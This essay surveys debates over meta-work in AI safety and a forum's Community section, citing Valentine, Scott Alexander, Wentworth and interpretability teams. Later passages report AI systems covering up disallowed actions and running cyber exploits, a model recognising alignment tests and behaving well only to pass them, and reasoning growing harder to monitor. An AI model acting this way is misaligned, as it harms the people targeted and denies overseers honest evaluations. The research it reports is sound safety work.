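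Later that year the staff judged that engagement with Community posts had probably fallen because of the section, although there had also been less big news to discuss. Their goal had been to stop these posts from crowding out others and to make the Forum less stressful, not to reduce engagement with them, and they thought the Forum had become healthier. When a user asked whether it was healthier than before FTX or only healthier than during the scandals, they admitted that they hadn't been thinking of the time before FTX. Growth in total engagement had meanwhile stalled, and they didn't know why.

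The section didn't remove community posts' advantage in votes, either. The editor of the Forum's newsletter compared posts that she considered similarly valuable, leaving out her top few choices. Community posts averaged about 100 karma and the others about 80. She called the comparison a bad sanity check, and it depends on one person's taste, but it suggests that the section changed where posts appeared more than how people voted.

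### Criticism in a separate section

The most serious objection was that a community's critics usually write about the community. A post arguing that a leading organisation had mishandled a scandal would go into the Community section, while most of that organisation's research would stay in the main list. Some users thought the movement had never properly accounted for its dealings with FTX, and that the new section made the subject easier to avoid without addressing that failure.

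The staff had thought from the start that this problem was the one most likely to make them reverse the change. When they reported the results, a discussion of an article in *Time* had 159 comments, and Community posts were still regularly the most viewed on the site. They had considered letting organisations' announcements back into the main list, but decided against it because the organisations would then have been more visible than their critics. Criticism of the movement's ideas, rather than its people and institutions, was supposed to stay in the main list.

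In a later exchange, a staff member who often decided where posts went said he didn't think of the section as a demotion. Fewer Community posts appeared each day, so each tended to stay visible for longer than a post in the main list, and some might even get more attention as a result, though he hadn't checked the statistics. This is a reasonable answer for regular users, who know where the section is and can leave it open, but less so for newcomers, who see a collapsed heading and may not know there is anything to look for. A colleague agreed that newcomers were less likely to see these posts and said this was intentional, because the posts were less relevant to them. Most arguments about the Forum's font are indeed less relevant to newcomers, but a newcomer deciding whether to trust the movement's institutions has good reason to read criticism of them. The colleague still thought the section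 was worth having, but could see a case for moving more criticism back to the front page and expected the staff to reconsider the arrangement.

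## Should AI-safety researchers spend less time on strategy?

In AI safety, "meta" can mean strategy (choosing which problems to work on), field-building (recruiting and funding people), or talking about the community and the minds of its members. People who attack one of these often defend or practise another, so a general call for less meta does little to settle which one researchers should do less of. Strategy is the hardest of the three to give up, because a researcher who stops thinking about which problem to work on is still working on a problem that someone had to choose.

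### Working on oneself first

In March 2022 Valentine, who co-founded CFAR in 2012 and left in 2018, published "We're already in AI takeoff" on LessWrong. He argued that people already live among superintelligences of a kind, which he called hypercreatures or egregores. He meant ideologies, institutions and other systems that spread through people and behave as if they had their own aims. He thought these systems distort how people think from childhood, and that anyone who hasn't dealt with this will bring the distortion to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. He therefore put work on oneself and on culture before technical research.

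Scott Alexander disagreed in a comment, naming six people as having contributed most to alignment and saying they had all succeeded by "focusing mostly on object-level questions". Yudkowsky and the alignment theorist Paul Christiano had contributed directly, the philosopher Toby Ord and the forecasting researcher Katja Grace theoretically, and the donors Holden Karnofsky and Sam Bankman-Fried indirectly. As far as Alexander knew, none had made a project of fighting egregores or cultivating their will. He added that people who pursued exotic rationality training tended to become navel-gazing and quarrelsome, and to achieve less. Valentine's reply suggests that Alexander had linked to his own April 2009 post, *Extreme Rationality*, which would make this dispute a direct continuation of the one on LessWrong that spring.

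Six chosen names are poor evidence of a negative correlation between inner work and success. If 90% of people in the field ignore inner work, and it makes no difference to success, the chance that six successful people would all have ignored it is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. To show a negative correlation, Alexander would have needed to compare the success rates of people who did such work and people who didn't. Another commenter thought that three of the six didn't fit. Ord worked mainly on influencing governments and public opinion, Yudkowsky had done most of his writing on the art of rationality, and Bankman-Fried was active in politics. Alexander had also credited all six with a strong understanding of their own biases. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed eight months later, and a jury eventually convicted him of fraud.

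The list is not evidence against strategy, since Karnofsky and Bankman-Fried mattered to alignment mainly because they decided where money went, and Grace is known for studying when advanced AI might arrive. Alexander used "object-level" to mean work on something other than one's own mind. Further down the thread, Valentine complained that people made bizarre assertions about what "AI researchers" or "governments" should do. Alexander defended strategic talk, replying that many LessWrong members could change what AI researchers did and that those with opinions about it should voice them.

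Valentine partly agreed. He had seen the same navel-gazing at CFAR, and it was a major reason he withdrew. But he thought Alexander had reversed cause and effect. In his view, people lose touch with physical reality because they are confused, and return to it when they think clearly. On his account, LessWrong existed because Yudkowsky noticed his own stupidity, was horrified, and worked enormously hard never to be that stupid again. Alexander asked what people should do if the essay was right, and how fighting egregores was any less of a distraction from the problem than the egregores were. Valentine said he was describing a problem, not proposing a research direction, which makes his view hard to test.

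Another reader came closest to Yudkowsky's argument about by-products, apparently without citing it. He said that movements that first try to free themselves from society's bad ideas have a success rate of zero, and that people escape those ideas only as a side effect of trying to get good at something. When someone offered the scientific revolution as a counterexample, the reply was that its leaders had wanted to know how objects fall. Both sides are partly right, since people such as Francis Bacon wrote at length about method while others were measuring things.

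*Consider chilling out in 2028*, which Valentine published in June 2025, has a clearer link to the posts of 2009. It describes the community's lost hope that "we can go forth and create the Art", nearly the title of Yudkowsky's closing essay. Valentine proposes that if the situation in 2028 feels much as it did in 2025, people should consider that inner emotional work may matter far more than "AI strategizing". He suspects that some talk of doom expresses old personal pain, and that people who share this pain make it worse by confirming one another's fears.

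Valentine admits that this would be hard to disprove. He has also said that he once used fear of the end of the world like an addictive drug, so he may be generalising from himself. A commenter objected to the date because most people he knew with fairly short timelines expected the critical period around 2032 to 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would tell them little. The condition already looks unlikely to hold. By December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic had reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that AI systems had carried out cyber exploits against real people and tried to cover up disallowed actions.

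### Research that can fail

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which studies what happens inside a neural network as it produces an answer, made a more practical case for getting on with research. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues explained why they had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They had found it easy to fool themselves, and now wanted every project to have a "proxy task", an objective task whose results would show whether they were getting closer to their real goal. They judged a proxy task by whether success at it would convince them they had made progress.

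The team had learned this from a disappointing year of work on sparse autoencoders in 2024. These tools break a network's internal activity into many simple features, only a few of which are active at once. The team improved the tools' scores for reconstructing the original activity from few features, but couldn't say what a better score meant for understanding the network. They learned far more from trying to use the tools. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built on these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and this turned out to be mostly false.

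Lindsey's team at Anthropic had provided a more encouraging example. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with this recognition, and when they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. Neel Nanda listed this work first among the case studies that had influenced him in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

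This resembles Yudkowsky's argument that people learn whether a method works by using it on something else, but Nanda and colleagues don't present the idea as his. They also weren't asking for less strategy. Their work in 2024 was clearly object-level, and they complained that they had measured the wrong thing. They wrote that in practice they think strategically "every so often", choose promising areas, and then look for projects within them.

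A researcher who works on theories of agency thought even this was too much. In a comment on the Google DeepMind post, he argued that planning for impact steers people away from important science, which usually comes from open-ended curiosity. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they invented them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. He thought much of the field no longer aspired to solve alignment and aimed instead to write a really persuasive memo for politicians. He thought this criticism applied less to interpretability.

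The examples of Newton and Darwin have the same weakness as Alexander's six names, since they leave out the many curious people who discovered nothing. Newton's curiosity also led him to spend years on alchemy. One reply was that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that people who expect such improvements to reduce the risk from AI should generally prefer them. The researcher had written as if everyone agreed that only a deep theory of intelligence would be enough, but many people disagree.

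### When thinking about strategy pays

The best argument for strategy in that discussion came from a reader who was driven mostly by curiosity. He pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that now worries people. He thought safety researchers who follow interesting questions may make things worse, and he feared that some of his own early interests, such as cryptocurrency, had done harm. He also thought the world changes too fast for intuition and good character to get things right on the first try. But he had said that people are very bad at reasoning about strategy, and the researcher took that as a reason to prefer plans that don't depend on such reasoning.

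An example shows what the disagreement is about. Suppose a researcher has 100 hours and two possible problems to work on. An hour on one produces 10 units of progress and an hour on the other produces 1, but nobody knows which is which. A researcher who picked at random and never reconsidered would make 550 units of progress on average. The researcher could instead spend the first 20 hours either thinking about the choice or trying one of the problems, and then choose.

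| First 20 hours | Chance of then choosing the better problem | Expected progress |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 60% | 512 |
| Thinking | 80% | 656 |
| Trying one problem | 50% | 550 |
| Trying one problem | 60% | 622 |
| Trying one problem | 80% | 766 |
| Trying one problem | 30% | 406 |

Thinking beats picking at random only if it raises the chance of a good choice to about 65%, which gives the same 25% gain per hour as in the earlier example about method. Trying a problem is better than thinking whenever it teaches the researcher as much, because those 20 hours also produce some work. This is the strongest reason to start work early. The exception is the last row, where the worse problem feels more rewarding and the trial makes the researcher more likely to stay with it.

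John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks most of the field is in that last row. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares it to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on getting an AI to reveal what it knows even when the sensors people rely on have been tampered with. She correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob works on having AIs debate each other, has some toy results to show, and keeps his funding. If 100 people start on each kind of problem, and each year 10% of the first group and 70% of the second carry on, then after two years 1 person is left on the hard problem and 49 on the easy one. The easy problem then has 98% of the researchers, even though nobody decided that it matters more.

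As Wentworth says, the easy problems might be the right ones, and this process would look the same if they were. He mostly assumes they aren't and links to other posts for the argument. His second explanation is that researchers glimpse the hard part of a problem, see no way to start, and flinch. Afterwards they tell themselves that solving a simpler version is useful progress, or that near-term AIs will solve the rest. This may well happen, but he adds that someone who flinches will always find some rationalisation, so no researcher's defence of an easier problem could count against his explanation. One commenter thought that if Wentworth were right, he should be able to convince the able and conscientious researchers the commenter knew. Trying to convince them would be a fairer test than guessing at their motives.

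Wentworth doesn't discuss Yudkowsky's 2009 posts, but his essay seriously challenges them. Yudkowsky assumed that people working on a hard problem would learn from the work when they were wrong. But if the most important problems give little feedback for years, people who insist on feedback will abandon those problems. Nanda and colleagues' check on proxy tasks helps somewhat, because it requires researchers to ask whether success on the task would bear on the real goal. But that is a question about strategy, which researchers can't answer just by working on the task.

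### Recruiting and training

Wentworth blames the problem mainly on recruitment. He writes that in recent years the main way into alignment has been through effective altruism student clubs, which attract ordinary science and engineering undergraduates. He thinks the central problems need roughly the ability and knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist. He has tried training people and found no substitute for years of technical study. He cites the people he met at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, as evidence that some researchers can make progress on the hard parts. But one of the conference's organisers felt ambivalent about the compliment and thought blanket dismissals of other research were silly.

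Wentworth supports building the field. His remedy, which is as meta as the student clubs, is to recruit physicists and give them their own venues, mostly separate from the existing community.

The usual case for field-building is that an hour of it can produce many hours of research. Suppose an experienced researcher spends 200 hours training a newcomer, who then works 1,500 hours a year for three years at a fifth of the researcher's productivity. The newcomer's work is worth 900 of the researcher's hours. If there was an even chance that the newcomer would have entered the field anyway, the training gets credit for 450, which is still more than twice the time it took. But if Wentworth is right about what the central problems require, the newcomer's productivity on them may be close to zero, and the researcher would have lost 200 hours.

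A whole organisation can also lose research time this way. Valentine recalls in *Consider chilling out in 2028* that when he joined the community in 2011, the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) was so busy with summer fellowships and a rationality camp that it got little research done. Some large donors were annoyed that their money wasn't visibly going to Yudkowsky's mathematical project. CFAR split off largely so that the research could happen. Valentine's view of CFAR's training supports Wentworth's. He says its staff knew how to gather impressive people "but not how to create them". He also thinks CFAR's main contribution may have been helping to inspire Elon Musk to create OpenAI, which many in AI safety would consider harmful.

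The table shows what each critic is objecting to.

| | Choosing problems | Building the field | The community and its members' minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | Defends discussing it | — | Doubts that inner work helps research |
| Valentine | Thinks it may matter less than inner work | Objects to recruiting through fear | Wants more work on oneself and on culture |
| The researcher who cited Newton | Objects to choosing by expected impact | Suspects effective altruism of spreading this habit | — |
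| Nanda and colleagues | Want it done occasionally and checked by experiment | — | — |
| Wentworth | Objects to the problems people choose | Wants physicists in place of students | — |

None of them is making the complaint in "Less Meta", which was about posts on a website.

### Two changes of course

About a decade after CFAR split off to protect MIRI's research, MIRI moved its main effort from technical research to public communication and policy. According to the researcher who cited Newton, Yudkowsky and others had stopped believing that fundamental progress on understanding intelligence was plausible. In Wentworth's terms, MIRI behaved like Alice. It had worked on the hard problem for years, concluded that it wasn't getting far enough, and turned to governance. More time on the mathematics might have changed MIRI's view of that work, but MIRI could not have learned from it whether governments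 would listen.

The decision also affected people outside the institute. MIRI had developed and promoted agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have beliefs and goals. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* wrote that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that any approach of that kind was doomed. The commenter has a stake in this, because they consider the broad aims of agent foundations essential to any serious work on alignment. But the worry is reasonable, since an organisation can be right that its own attempt failed without having shown that all others would fail, and outsiders may not notice the difference.

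Anthropic's interpretability team changed direction but kept doing technical research. Its main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey announced on 3 December 2026 that over the past year the team had moved toward work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and toward new ways of describing how models think. One reason was that people may soon learn less from reading what a model writes as it reasons. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic also needed people to investigate why its models had misbehaved, and the explanation often depends on what a model was "thinking" at the time.

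The decision by Lindsey's team fits Yudkowsky's view that people should learn from working on real problems, because most of the reasons for it came from what the researchers and their colleagues had seen models do. Nothing suggests that the team took the idea from him. It was still a large strategic decision, since it changed what a whole team would work on. A team that had resolved to discuss strategy less might have kept to the older plan for longer.

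The new horizon is much shorter than the ten years that the researcher who cited Newton already found too restrictive. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a defence of the older goal, points to progress in finding simpler and more faithful descriptions of the circuits inside networks, and argues that such understanding makes it much easier to work out what is going on. That could be more useful than anything a team can finish in 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year before Anthropic's did, so if both have misjudged how long the older approach needs, they have made the same mistake at about the same time.
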